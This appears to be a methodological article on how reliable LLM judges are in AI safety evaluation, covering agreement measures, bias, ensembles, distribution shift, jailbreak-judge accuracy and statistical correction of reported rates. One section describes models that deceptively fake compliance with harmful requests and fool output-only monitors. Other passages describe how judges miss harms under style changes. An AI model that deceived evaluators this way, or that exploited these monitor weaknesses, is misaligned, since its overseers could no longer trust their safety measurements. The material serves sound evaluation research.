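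α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Suppose a judge reads 100 responses in English and again in French, and changes its verdict on four of them. Agreement is 96% in each row of this table, but alpha depends on how the 96 unchanged verdicts divide between categories.

| Safe in both languages | Unsafe in both | Different verdicts | Overlap | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
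| 48 | 48 | 4 | 96% | 0.92 |
| 94 | 2 | 4 | 96% | 0.48 |
| 96 | 0 | 4 | 96% | −0.02 |

In the table's first row, the judge's "unsafe" verdicts clearly depend on the response's content. In the last row, there is no evidence of this, because the judge never labels the same response unsafe twice.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, used both measures. GPT-4o Mini answered 300 questions that called for regulated advice or automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score, and 56 about violence and other overt harms. Google Translate put the questions and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. GPT-4o Mini also wrote ten new versions of each of the 300 advice answers, for example with a more formal tone or with the verdict at the end. Six judges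 then gave yes/no ratings on six criteria: refusal, safety, helpfulness, explanation, warnings and cultural sensitivity. The table shows how consistently each judge applied the safety criterion, with alpha first and overlap in brackets.

| Judge | Advice, across languages | Advice, across rewordings | Overt harm, across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 (87%) | 0.34 (78%) | 0.80 (95%) |
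| GPT-4o Mini | undefined (100%) | 0.13 (99%) | 0.50 (85%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.58 (80%) | 0.65 (85%) | 0.76 (94%) |
| Command A | 0.09 (99%) | 0.08 (98%) | 0.37 (95%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 (98%) | 0.49 (98%) | 0.79 (97%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.29 (99%) | 0.63 (98%) | 0.75 (95%) |

When judging advice in different languages, Haiku has the lowest overlap but the highest alpha. It used both verdicts often and mostly gave the same one to different translations of the same answer. GPT-4o Mini gave every answer the same safety verdict in every language, so its overlap is perfect and its alpha can't be calculated. The test therefore can't show whether GPT-4o Mini would recognise dangerous advice.

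A low alpha doesn't prove that a judge is erratic, though. Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that alpha can be low because one verdict dominates, so they also report overlap. Command A changed few of its verdicts, but it nearly always gave the same verdict, so there was little variation to measure. Adding more examples of clearly unsafe advice to the test would help more than choosing a different statistic.

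Some of the changed verdicts may also have been reasonable. The ten rewordings included a more enthusiastic version and a more cautious one with words such as "may" and "appears". Cautious advice is arguably safer, so a judge that rated it differently would be less consistent for a good reason. Machine translation can also change the meaning, and people did not check all the variants thoroughly. These results therefore probably overstate how inconsistent the judges were.

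Other cases look like plain errors. Gemini rated the Hindi version of one answer unsafe because it lacked warnings, but rated the English original safe even though it lacked the same warnings. According to the researchers, this judge was generally better at detecting what an answer contained than what it left out. If two versions have the same meaning and get contradictory verdicts, at least one verdict must be wrong, so a translation test can uncover misses without any labels.

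### Different judges on the same item

The six judges disagreed with each other more than with themselves. On the safety of the advice answers in English, alpha across judges was −0.04, although overlap was 74%. For overt harm, alpha was 0.60 and overlap was 92%. Within the overt-harm questions, the judges agreed most on whether the model had refused to answer (0.90), which is usually obvious from the text, and least on whether the answer was culturally sensitive (0.03).

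One judge may account for much of the disagreement about advice. Haiku called most of the answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. If one of six judges calls everything unsafe and the other five call everything safe, 10 of the 15 pairs agree, so the overlap is 67%. Alpha is −0.2, even though no judge has made a random error. The judges are applying different definitions of safety, and a rubric that specified whether such advice is acceptable might remove most of the disagreement. All six are mid-sized or older models, and newer ones might agree more on what the criterion means.

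Disagreement between judges is visible, but when they agree, the developer still has to check whether the verdict is right or the judges share a weakness. An attack on one judge can push others towards the same wrong verdict, and models from one company can share habits without any attack. According to Apollo Research, Claude judges often identified a violation correctly but discounted it when the work looked local or internal. A second Claude judge would probably discount the same violations.

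Podkopaev, a researcher at Amazon, proposes giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated (Podkopaev, 2026, *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*). This would stop five near-copies of one model from outvoting two different ones. But good judges also agree because they are right. In Apollo's data, larger models agreed more even across companies, and the two models that agreed most, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were also among the best judges. Some reference labels are needed to tell whether judges agree because they are right or because they make the same errors.

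### Judges that favour similar models

A judge may also score answers too highly when it or a related model wrote them. This is hard to measure, because a strong model's answers may really be better. Suppose people prefer model A's answers to model B's 70% of the time, and A, as judge, prefers its own 75% of the time. A seems to favour itself by 25 percentage points when compared with an even split, but by only 5 points when compared with the human choices. Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, criticise the usual measures for mixing up a model's ability with its self-preference.

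*Play Favorites* (2025) uses expert human ratings as a baseline for detecting bias in automated judges. Nine models, including versions of Llama 3, GPT, Mistral and Claude, answered almost 600 prompts and then judged the answers on six dimensions. The study found that judges favoured their own answers and those of models from the same family.

Even with a human baseline, part of the apparent favouritism may come from hard questions. A model that gets a question wrong will often fail to recognise a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote that answer. A fairer test compares how often the judge accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts another model's wrong answers to the same questions. If the two rates are equal, the judge is weak on those questions but isn't favouring itself.

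These studies concern the quality of answers. A judge that favors a related model's style won't necessarily overlook its deception, but the possibility matters for safety comparisons. Bloom's published benchmarks used Claude Opus 4.1 to evaluate 16 models from several developers, including Anthropic. Scoring the same transcripts with another company's judge would show whether the Claude models keep their rankings. If they didn't, people would have to read the disputed transcripts to find out which judge was biased.

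### What averaging can remove

When judges disagree, a natural response is to average their scores. How much this helps depends on how far their errors are correlated. Suppose each of k scores has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their mean is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

(kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²) / k² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

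Only the second term shrinks as k grows. The table shows how much of a single judge's error variance remains.

| Correlation between errors | 2 scores | 5 scores | Unlimited scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 44% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 76% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 92% | 90% |

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.7, averaging five scores leaves 76% of the error variance of a single score. The typical size of an error is the square root of the variance, so it falls by only 13%. Five such judges are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones (1/0.76), by the same formula that Kohli applied to his panel of nine. Averaging also doesn't reduce an error that all the judges share on every transcript. For example, if each judge scores two points too low, the average is also two points too low.

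The formula also works for repeated runs of one judge. Part of the judge's error on a transcript repeats in every run and the rest varies, and ρ is the share of the error variance that repeats. For a stable judge, ρ is close to 1, so averaging removes almost none of the error. This fits Apollo's finding that its most stable judges, including Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, gained little from repeated calls, and that the gains were concentrated in smaller models such as GPT-5.4 Mini. Even for small models, making the second call to a different model was better in almost all cases.

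By the formula, averaging two Claude models whose errors have a correlation of 0.78 would leave 89% of the error variance. Apollo found no comparable pattern within the Gemini family, and all of its best ensembles of two or three judges combined models from different companies.

The gain was modest for the best judges. Opus 4.8 alone had an average error of about 0.88 points on the ten-point scale. Adding GPT-5.5 reduced this to 0.85, and also adding Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced it to 0.82. The total reduction was about 7%, measured on the same transcripts Apollo used to pick the combinations. This is roughly what the formula predicts for three equally good judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.8.

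A correlation that high between companies may partly reflect errors in the reference labels. If Apollo's model-made reference score is two points too high on some transcript, every judge appears to be two points too low, and their errors look correlated even if the judges have nothing in common. This could inflate all the correlations and make averaging look less useful than it is, but it can't explain why Claude models resemble each other more than Gemini models do.

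Mixed ensembles look more attractive on cost. Apollo found that averaging two cheap models often beat a single run of an expensive one. The pair it recommends, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano, costs $0.044 per transcript, compared with $0.42 for Opus 4.8, or $440 instead of $4,200 for the 10,000 transcripts in the running example.

### Majority votes and vetoes

For yes/no verdicts, the equivalent of averaging is a majority vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

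0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the vote is right 80% of the time. If they give the same verdict, as if they were one judge, on 70% of transcripts and judge the rest independently, the correlation between their errors is 0.7 and the vote is right 82.9% of the time.

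A majority vote can catch fewer failures than a single judge when each judge misses most of them. In AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, researchers at the National University of Singapore asked 14 models to check feedback that the same models had written on 366 faulty school programs. The judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If 14 judges each caught 25% of the invalid items independently, a majority of at least eight would flag only about 1% of them. Requiring only four judges to flag an item would raise that to about 48%. If each judge also wrongly flagged 4% of valid items independently, four or more would flag only about 0.2% of those items.

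Real judges' errors are not independent, but AICET also found that a veto worked much better than a majority vote. Majority voting reduced the largest error in any model's estimated quality from 17.6% to only 14.8%. The veto, which counted feedback as invalid whenever at least 4 of the 14 judges rejected it, reduced that error to 2.8%. It also handled missing verdicts better, which mattered because about 10% of the judges' outputs were malformed or absent.

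The right number of votes to require depends on the judges. Requiring four votes out of 14 suits judges that rarely raise false alarms but miss a lot. If 14 independent judges each had the running example's false-positive rate of 3%, requiring only one vote would flag about 35% of the honest transcripts. AICET's task was code feedback, with models from 2025, so a developer would have to use labelled transcripts to choose the number again for deception.

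### Google's advice on auditing judges

In October 2026, Google recommended a three-part audit that includes many of the same checks, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), a report for the trade publication IT Brief. Teams should first run the judge repeatedly on the same output and measure how much its scores vary. They should then compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance. Finally, they should use several judges, either by giving each one a single criterion or by running at least two different models on the same output.

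Large swings in scores between runs can mean that the rubric is too ambiguous, which is how Google interprets them, but the judge model can also be a cause. In Bloom's test, GPT-5's scores varied considerably on material that Claude judges scored almost identically every time. Before rewriting the rubric, a team could run a second model on the same transcripts. If only one model's scores vary, that model is probably at least part of the problem. Rodrigues's study of reported errors showed that small swings don't mean the rubric is good.

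Using a separate judge for each criterion is meant to prevent a halo effect, where polished writing raises the accuracy score. It also avoids the long lists of rules that made Liao and colleagues' judges more lenient, but false alarms from many separate checks can add up.

The advice to use at least two models would be stronger if it specified models from different companies, given how similar some of Apollo's same-company judges were. Google also suggests that consensus between models can help teams notice when evaluation quality is getting worse, without immediate human review. Growing disagreement is a useful warning, but two judges can get worse together, for example when a new kind of failure appears that neither detects. Their agreement would then stay high, so people should still read a random sample of the transcripts on which the judges agree.

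## Performance on material unlike the validation set

A judge's measured error rates describe its performance on the transcripts used to test it. The rates can change if a developer uses the same judge with a new model, another style of writing, an unfamiliar topic or a different safety policy. Researchers call this distribution shift.

Sometimes only the mix of cases changes. Suppose the judge in the running example catches 95% of blatant deception but 35% of subtle deception. If three-quarters of the deceptive transcripts in the validation set are blatant, its overall true-positive rate is 80% (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35). If a newer model deceives subtly three times out of four, the rate falls to 50%. A developer could have predicted this drop only if they had recorded the two rates separately.

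A judge can also rely on a feature that merely accompanied, in the validation set, the characteristic it is meant to detect. For example, a judge might call an answer safe whenever it contains an apology. If 80% of the safe answers in the validation set apologise and 5% of the unsafe ones do, this judge has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 20%. It would flag every answer from a model that never apologises. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) warns that high agreement with human labels can't rule out such a shortcut. Evaluators have to check separately how the judge treats safe answers without apologies and unsafe answers with them.

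### Changes of style

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested this directly by asking 11 models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, which of two answers was safer. In one test, both answers contained the same harmful content, but one began with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always preferred the apologetic copy, which produced the paper's headline figure of a 98% shift. Cohere's Command R shifted 49 points towards the copy without the apology, while the larger Command R Plus correctly judged nearly all the pairs to be ties.

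The 98% figure comes from an artificial test in which the two answers differed only in the apology. In a more realistic test, the answers came from different models, and adding an apology to all of one model's answers changed its win rate by at most 15 percentage points. Swapping the order of the answers had a larger effect, up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku, and making an answer wordier had almost none. Still, a 15-point change would be enough to make one of two equally safe models look clearly safer.

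The judges that agreed best with people were not reliably the ones that resisted these changes. A panel of three models, chosen partly for their opposing biases, was less sensitive to the changes than most single judges, but apologies and answer order still affected it. All 11 models are now old, and the size of each bias is probably different in current models.

In *Know Thy Judge*, a workshop paper, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite whole answers, 50 harmful and 50 harmless, from an existing dataset as bullet points, as news reports and as stories. A person who labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels matched those labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed which answers were harmful. The researchers tested four judges built for safety work, including the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a benchmark of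 harmful requests. The judges did worst on the stories, as these counts show (calculated from the published rates).

| Judge | Harmful answers missed: original | Harmful answers missed: story | False alarms: original | False alarms: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| LlamaGuard | 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
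| WildGuard | 1 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%. This increase is unlikely to be due to chance, because the classifier was tested on the same 50 harmful answers in both styles, but its exact size is uncertain. WildGuard's increase comes from five answers and could more easily be due to chance.

Three of the judges also raised fewer false alarms on the stories, so they were partly just flagging less of everything. For WildGuard, the drop in false alarms nearly offset the rise in missed harmful answers, and accuracy fell only from 93% to 91%. A lower threshold for stories might recover much of that loss. The HarmBench classifier made 25 errors instead of 17, so it also became worse at telling harmful answers from harmless ones. LlamaGuard instead became slightly stricter, so a developer would have to correct for the effect of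 storytelling on each judge separately.

Rewriting answers as bullet points slightly improved the performance of all four judges. A validation set made of bulleted lists would therefore overstate how well a judge will perform on role-play or fiction. Eiras and colleagues also found that deliberate attacks can make some judges rate every harmful answer as safe.

RAND's stress tests suggest that the problem extends beyond these models. Dev and colleagues ran preliminary experiments with four judges on four benchmarks, covering safety, persuasion, misuse and agent behaviour. They found no judge that was reliable across all four benchmarks. Changes in formatting, wording or length were enough to cause failures.

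### New topics and other policies

Some changes in context should change a judge's verdict. A request for a scene of drug use might be acceptable on a site for novelists but not in a school's homework assistant, and a developer would normally explain this in the rubric. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested whether judges follow such instructions. It used 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and mostly asked them whether a user's request was safe.

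The judges were about as accurate with the researchers' standard definition of safety in the prompt as with no definition. The models had presumably learned a similar definition in training, so this result alone doesn't show that they ignored the one in the prompt. The researchers then changed the policy. One version treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. A stricter version treated every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a question about where to find help. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, although the new policies required changes to more than 15%.

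If 15 verdicts in every 100 should change and only five do, at least 10 are wrong under the new policy. The developer could easily overlook this loss, because it might still be quoting an agreement figure measured under the old policy. A judge that matched 90% of the old labels and didn't adapt at all would match only about 78% of the new ones, if its earlier errors were spread evenly.

The judges could apparently have followed the new policies more closely than they did. When Alloula and colleagues kept the same definitions but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class A" and "class B", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as with the original labels. Most of them also handled an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, although the Claude models got 15% to 35% of the answers wrong when the material was harmful in the ordinary sense. The word "safety", or obviously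 harmful content, seems to make the judges return to the boundary they learned in training.

Neutral labels are easy to try, but they didn't make the judges follow the policies fully. Measuring accuracy only on cases where the developer's policy and the usual one disagree is more informative than using a random sample, where the many cases on which both policies agree would hide the problem. The two altered policies were rather extreme, and judges might adapt better to a small exception. It is unclear whether the effect extends to deception, since a model's concept of deception may be less fixed than its concept of self-harm.

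Judges performed better when they were given facts they lacked. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 English requests containing slang or events from after July 2025, later than most of the models' training data. Judges had to know what the new term meant to tell whether a request was safe. A short explanation of the term raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, and Command A's by 0.19. Explanations meant for other requests did little to lower their scores.

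Adding worked examples to the judge's prompt, as developers often do, hardly helped. On the multilingual requests, two to four correct examples raised the average F1 from 0.68 to 0.71, and examples with deliberately swapped labels raised it to 0.69. If wrong examples do about as well as correct ones, a developer can't count on a few examples to teach the judge a new boundary.

### Judging jailbreaks

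Jailbreaks are attacks that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Researchers compare them by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack is judged to have produced a harmful answer. An automated judge usually makes that decision. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) presents the most damaging evidence so far about such judges. It applies five types of attack to four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 32B, and the 1B and 27B versions of Gemma 3) and compares the verdicts of four judges with 6,642 human labels.

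The accuracy test used 2,746 answers, selected so that every combination of model and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was hardly better, at 57% or 53% (the paper reports both figures). Changing the threshold would not have solved the problem. For example, JailJudge's area under the ROC curve on Llama's answers ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 (0.5 is random), depending on the attack.

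The effect of an attack also depended on the model. When the researchers asked for harmful content without disguising the request, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama's answers and up to 58% of the larger Gemma's. So a judge would need to be tested on combinations of model and attack, not just on each attack with one model and each model with one attack. Four models and five attacks make 20 combinations, and even 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers for each would require 2,000 labels.

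The HarmBench classifier did much better when Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested it on 596 answers from the set its developers had used to validate it.

| Material | Result for the HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|
| Its own validation set (Gao) | Caught 97% of harmful answers; 84% of its flags were right |
| 100 answers in their original style (Eiras and colleagues) | 83% accuracy |
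| The same answers as stories (Eiras and colleagues) | 75% accuracy |
| Gemma 3 27B, undisguised requests (*A Coin Flip for Safety*) | Up to 58% accuracy |
| Llama 3.1 8B, undisguised requests (*A Coin Flip for Safety*) | 45% accuracy |

All the accuracy figures come from balanced sets, so a difference in prevalence doesn't explain the decline. Gao also found that a judge built for the task isn't always worse than a general one. Three chat models he prompted to judge the same 596 answers caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones.

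In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the four judges' verdicts on several kinds of harmful request were nearly unanimous, yet mostly contradicted the human labels. The researchers also checked how often a judge was right on answers that the other three had got wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, each would have been right about as often as usual, but at least three of the four were right only 17% to 30% of the time. Errors in the human labels may explain some of this. Having a second person relabel the answers that every judge seems to have got wrong, without seeing the first label, would show how much of the effect remains.

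### Is it really a coin flip?

The title's comparison is accurate for the answers that the researchers labelled, but those weren't a random sample of what the models had produced. The researchers kept only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are the easiest answers to judge, and the harmless answers that remained were ones that a language model had mistaken for harmful.

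A judge can do well overall even if it is close to guessing on the answers another judge has flagged. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers to harmful requests are harmful. A first judge flags 90 of the harmful answers and 90 of the harmless ones, and a second judge then reads all 1,000.

| | Answers flagged by the first judge | Answers not flagged by the first judge | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90, of which the second judge flags 81 | 10, of which it flags 2 | 100, of which it flags 83 |
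| Harmless | 90, of which the second judge flags 72 | 810, of which it flags none | 900, of which it flags 72 |

On the 180 answers that the first judge flagged, the second judge is right 55% of the time. On all 1,000 answers, it is right 91% of the time, with a true-positive rate of 83% and a false-positive rate of 8%. Nobody knows whether the accuracy of the four judges in the study would rise this much on a full set of answers. The example only shows that a judge with 55% accuracy on pre-selected answers can perform very differently overall.

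The same selection makes it impossible to calculate the judges' overall miss rates. Human labellers never saw any harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed, and the other judges might have caught or missed those answers. The selection also weakens the paper's finding that answers didn't become more harmful as an attack was refined over many steps. The researchers suggest that refining an attack reduces refusals without making the answers more harmful. But since they had filtered out most refusals, the sample could hardly have shown a drop in refusals, which is the main way a refined attack might be more effective.

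The judges were also relatively old open models. The HarmBench classifier, for instance, is built on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. A current frontier model with a good rubric would probably do better, though Dev and colleagues' results are a reason to test this. The human labels recorded whether a model had complied with the request, not whether its answer would help someone do harm. A judge that scores answers on how much they would help could legitimately disagree with these labels.

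The paper's counts of 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers contradict its percentages, which affects how bad the results look. If the counts are right, only 22% of the answers that StrongREJECT had flagged were harmful. The size of the balanced sample doesn't show which figures are right, because it implies only that the smaller group contained at least 1,373 answers. It's worth checking the latest version of the paper before quoting the share of false alarms.

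The findings that survive these objections still matter for jailbreak research. Attack success rates count the answers that a judge flags, so flagged answers are the right place to look for false alarms, and rechecking them with another judge of the same generation would have helped little. The researchers propose a benchmark limited to 41 kinds of request that judges handle more consistently, which raises average accuracy to 70%. A 30% error rate is still high, and the benchmark would leave out the requests that judges handle least reliably, some of which may concern the most serious harms.

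### When any flagged attempt counts as a success

Many attacks try again and again. One called best-of-N sends many altered versions of a request, and researchers usually count the request as a success if the judge flags any of the answers. Each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm. If all n answers are harmless and the judge's errors are independent, the probability of at least one flag is

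1 − (1 − FPR)ⁿ

| False-positive rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3% | 3% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

If a judge has a false-positive rate of 1%, an attack that never works would appear to succeed on 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each. The judge in the running example, with a rate of 3%, would report a success rate of 95%. Either judge would look acceptable in an ordinary validation test, where it scores each answer once.

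In practice, a judge's errors are not independent, so repeated attempts add fewer false successes, and how many fewer depends on how the errors are spread across requests. If a judge always raises a false alarm on one request in 100 and never on the others, more attempts don't add any false successes, and the reported rate stays at 1%. Most judges probably fall between this case and full independence. A developer can measure the effect by running the full number of attempts with requests or models for which harmful answers are practically impossible, and counting how often the judge reports a success.

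Repeated attempts can also raise the genuine success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that the rate for single attempts and the rate for the best of many are different quantities, and that ranking one against the other is like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. Two models could each comply with 10% of harmful requests on a single attempt. If the first model always complies with the same 10 requests out of 100 and never with the rest, its rate after 50 attempts per request is still 10%. If the second has a 10% chance of complying with any request on each attempt, its rate after 50 attempts is 99.5%.

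Chouldechova and colleagues saw signs of this with 100 harmful prompts. Raising the tested model's temperature left the average single-attempt success rate mostly unchanged except at the highest settings, but greatly changed how success was distributed across the prompts. An attack that combines a higher temperature with many attempts could therefore seem powerful when most of its advantage comes from the number of attempts.

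They also distinguished between two ways of handling a batch of answers. A separate scoring model can pick the most promising answer for the judge to assess, or the judge can do both jobs. If the judge does both, it effectively searches the whole batch for anything it would flag, including answers it would flag by mistake. With a separate scorer, the judge assesses only one answer and has one chance to be wrong. The scorer may still pick answers that tend to fool the judge, especially if the two models are similar, so using a separate scorer reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

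*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows how much a judge's false alarms can change a ranking of attacks. The researchers multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision on that attack's answers. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The correction is rough because it removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful answers the judge missed. Still, the comparison shows that an attack can rank first mainly because it gives the judge many chances to err.

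The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request. If a quarter of an attack's flagged answers are really harmful, one flagged answer gives a 25% chance that the attack worked. The chance that at least one is harmful rises to 76% with five flagged answers and 94% with ten, again assuming that the judge's errors are independent. If the judge keeps flagging the same harmless phrase, ten flags provide little more evidence than one. Having a person read the flagged answers is more dependable, and the reader can stop at the first harmful answer to each request, which reduces the work.

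### Answers that sound harmful but are useless

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes models that respond to some harmful requests by pretending to comply. Their answers sound dangerous but are subtly wrong or otherwise harmless in practice, which even a careful reader can miss. These answers fooled every jailbreak monitor tested that reads only a model's output. More capable models were better at producing them, and the tendency to do so varied unpredictably even within a model family. A judge validated on one model might therefore have to grade many more such answers from its successor.

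Whether the judge has made an error depends on what it is supposed to measure. Flagging a fake recipe is correct if the rubric asks whether the model refused, but it is a false alarm if a developer uses the share of flagged answers to estimate how much help the model would give a criminal. If a judge flags 40 answers out of 100 and 30 of those would not work, the model complied, or appeared to, 40 times but gave usable help only 10 times. Human labels for compliance, like those in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, can't distinguish usable answers from unusable ones, and an annotator without expert knowledge of the subject might not be able to either.

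An expert who noticed the errors could make the opposite mistake and conclude that the model lacks the knowledge to do the harmful thing, when it had withheld that knowledge. A change in the model's training or a different attack could bring out the correct answer, so a test of dangerous capabilities would have understated the risk.

The researchers could reliably detect the dishonest answers with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) instead of its text. This suggests that the model contained information about the deception even when its output didn't reveal it. Outside testers who use a model through a commercial interface normally can't use probes because they don't have access to its activations. The practical alternative for them is to have specialists check what share of a sample of the flagged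 answers would work, and to report that share separately from the compliance rate.

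## How judge errors distort reported rates and comparisons

Benchmarks and audits usually publish one number per model, such as the share of its transcripts that contain deception. If that number is the share a judge flagged, it includes the judge's false alarms and leaves out the deceptive transcripts it missed. These errors rarely cancel out, but a developer who knows how often the judge makes each kind can work out their effect on the published number.

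### From the true rate to the reported rate

With p again standing for prevalence, a judge flags this share of transcripts:

reported rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

In the running example, correct flags make up 1.6% of all transcripts (0.80 × 0.02) and false alarms make up 2.94% (0.03 × 0.98). The developer would therefore report a rate of 4.54%, more than twice the true rate of 2%. Judging more transcripts wouldn't fix this. With 10,000 transcripts, the usual 95% interval is narrow, from 4.1% to 4.9%, but it excludes the true rate.

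| True rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 0.5% | 3.4% |
| 2% | 4.5% |
| 13% | 13% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 60% | 49% |

The same judge overstates true rates below 13% and understates those above it. Its false positives and false negatives cancel only when the true rate equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 13% for this judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, which overstates every true rate below 75%.

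### Undoing the errors

Solving the equation for p gives a correction:

corrected rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the running example, this gives (4.54 − 3) / (80 − 3), or 2%. The denominator is Youden's J, here 0.77. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for automated judges.

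The correction for judge errors was tested on data from Chatbot Arena, a platform where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, misestimated the win rates of all six models in the test, and the correction brought the average error close to zero. The test conditions favoured the correction, because the judge's error rates were measured on a random tenth of the same data.

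A developer who has only a judge's precision and recall can use an equivalent formula:

corrected rate = reported rate × precision / recall

Multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by its recall adds back the misses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected its attack success rates for precision but not for recall. Because precision depends on how common positive cases are, this correction works only if the validation set has the same mix of cases as the material being judged.

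*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 31,132 "skills", packages of instructions and code that people install to extend AI agents. Its detector, which relies partly on language models, flagged 26.1% of the skills as vulnerable. On hand-labelled skills, the detector had a precision of 86.7% and a recall of 82.5%. If the hand-labelled skills were a random sample of those scanned, correcting for the detector's errors gives a vulnerable share of 27.4%, close to the reported rate. If half of the hand-labelled skills were vulnerable, the same precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of 12.7%, and the corrected share is only 19%. The numbers of true and false positives and negatives in the hand-labelled set would show which estimate is closer.

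### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The corrected rate inherits uncertainty from the sample of judged transcripts and from the labelled transcripts used to estimate each error rate. Lee and colleagues combine these in one formula. With R for the reported rate, n for the number of judged transcripts, and m₀ and m₁ for the numbers of honest and deceptive transcripts in the validation set, it is

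variance ≈ [R(1 − R)/n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J²

If the developer estimated the running example's error rates from 1,000 honest and 50 deceptive transcripts, the corrected rate is 2% plus or minus 1.5 percentage points. About 83% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate, 13% from the sample of 10,000 judged transcripts and 4% from uncertainty about the true-positive rate. Labelling 10,000 honest transcripts instead of 1,000 would halve the 1.5-point margin, while judging millions more transcripts would narrow it only to 1.4 points.

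Fifty deceptive transcripts are enough here, although they leave the true-positive rate very uncertain. At a prevalence of 2%, even a large error in that rate changes the number of flags only slightly, while an error of one percentage point in the false-positive rate changes it by 98 per 10,000 transcripts.

Lee and colleagues offer a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between honest and deceptive transcripts. In the running example, the rule recommends labelling about eight honest transcripts for every deceptive one, whereas minimising the variance directly gives about 21 for every one. The rule uses the reported rate in place of the true rate, which works poorly when false alarms inflate the reported rate this much.

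### When the judge can barely tell the difference

Dividing by J makes the correction unstable for weak judges. The next table again uses a prevalence of 2%, 10,000 judged transcripts and 1,050 labelled transcripts.

| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | J | Reported rate | Margin on the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3% | 0.77 | 4.5% | ±1.5 points |
| 50% | 10% | 0.40 | 10.8% | ±4.9 points |
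| 40% | 30% | 0.10 | 30.2% | ±29 points |

With the last judge, a one-point error in the reported rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. The result would be compatible with deception in anywhere from none to almost a third of the transcripts. If J is zero, the judge flags honest and deceptive transcripts equally often, so the reported rate contains no information about how common deception is.

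The correction can also produce a negative rate, which is impossible. If the running example's judge flagged 2.5% of a new model's transcripts, the corrected rate would be −0.6%. A slightly negative result can be due to chance, and Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at zero. A clearly negative result usually means the judge's false-positive rate is lower on the new model than on the validation set. Reporting it as 0% would hide that difference.

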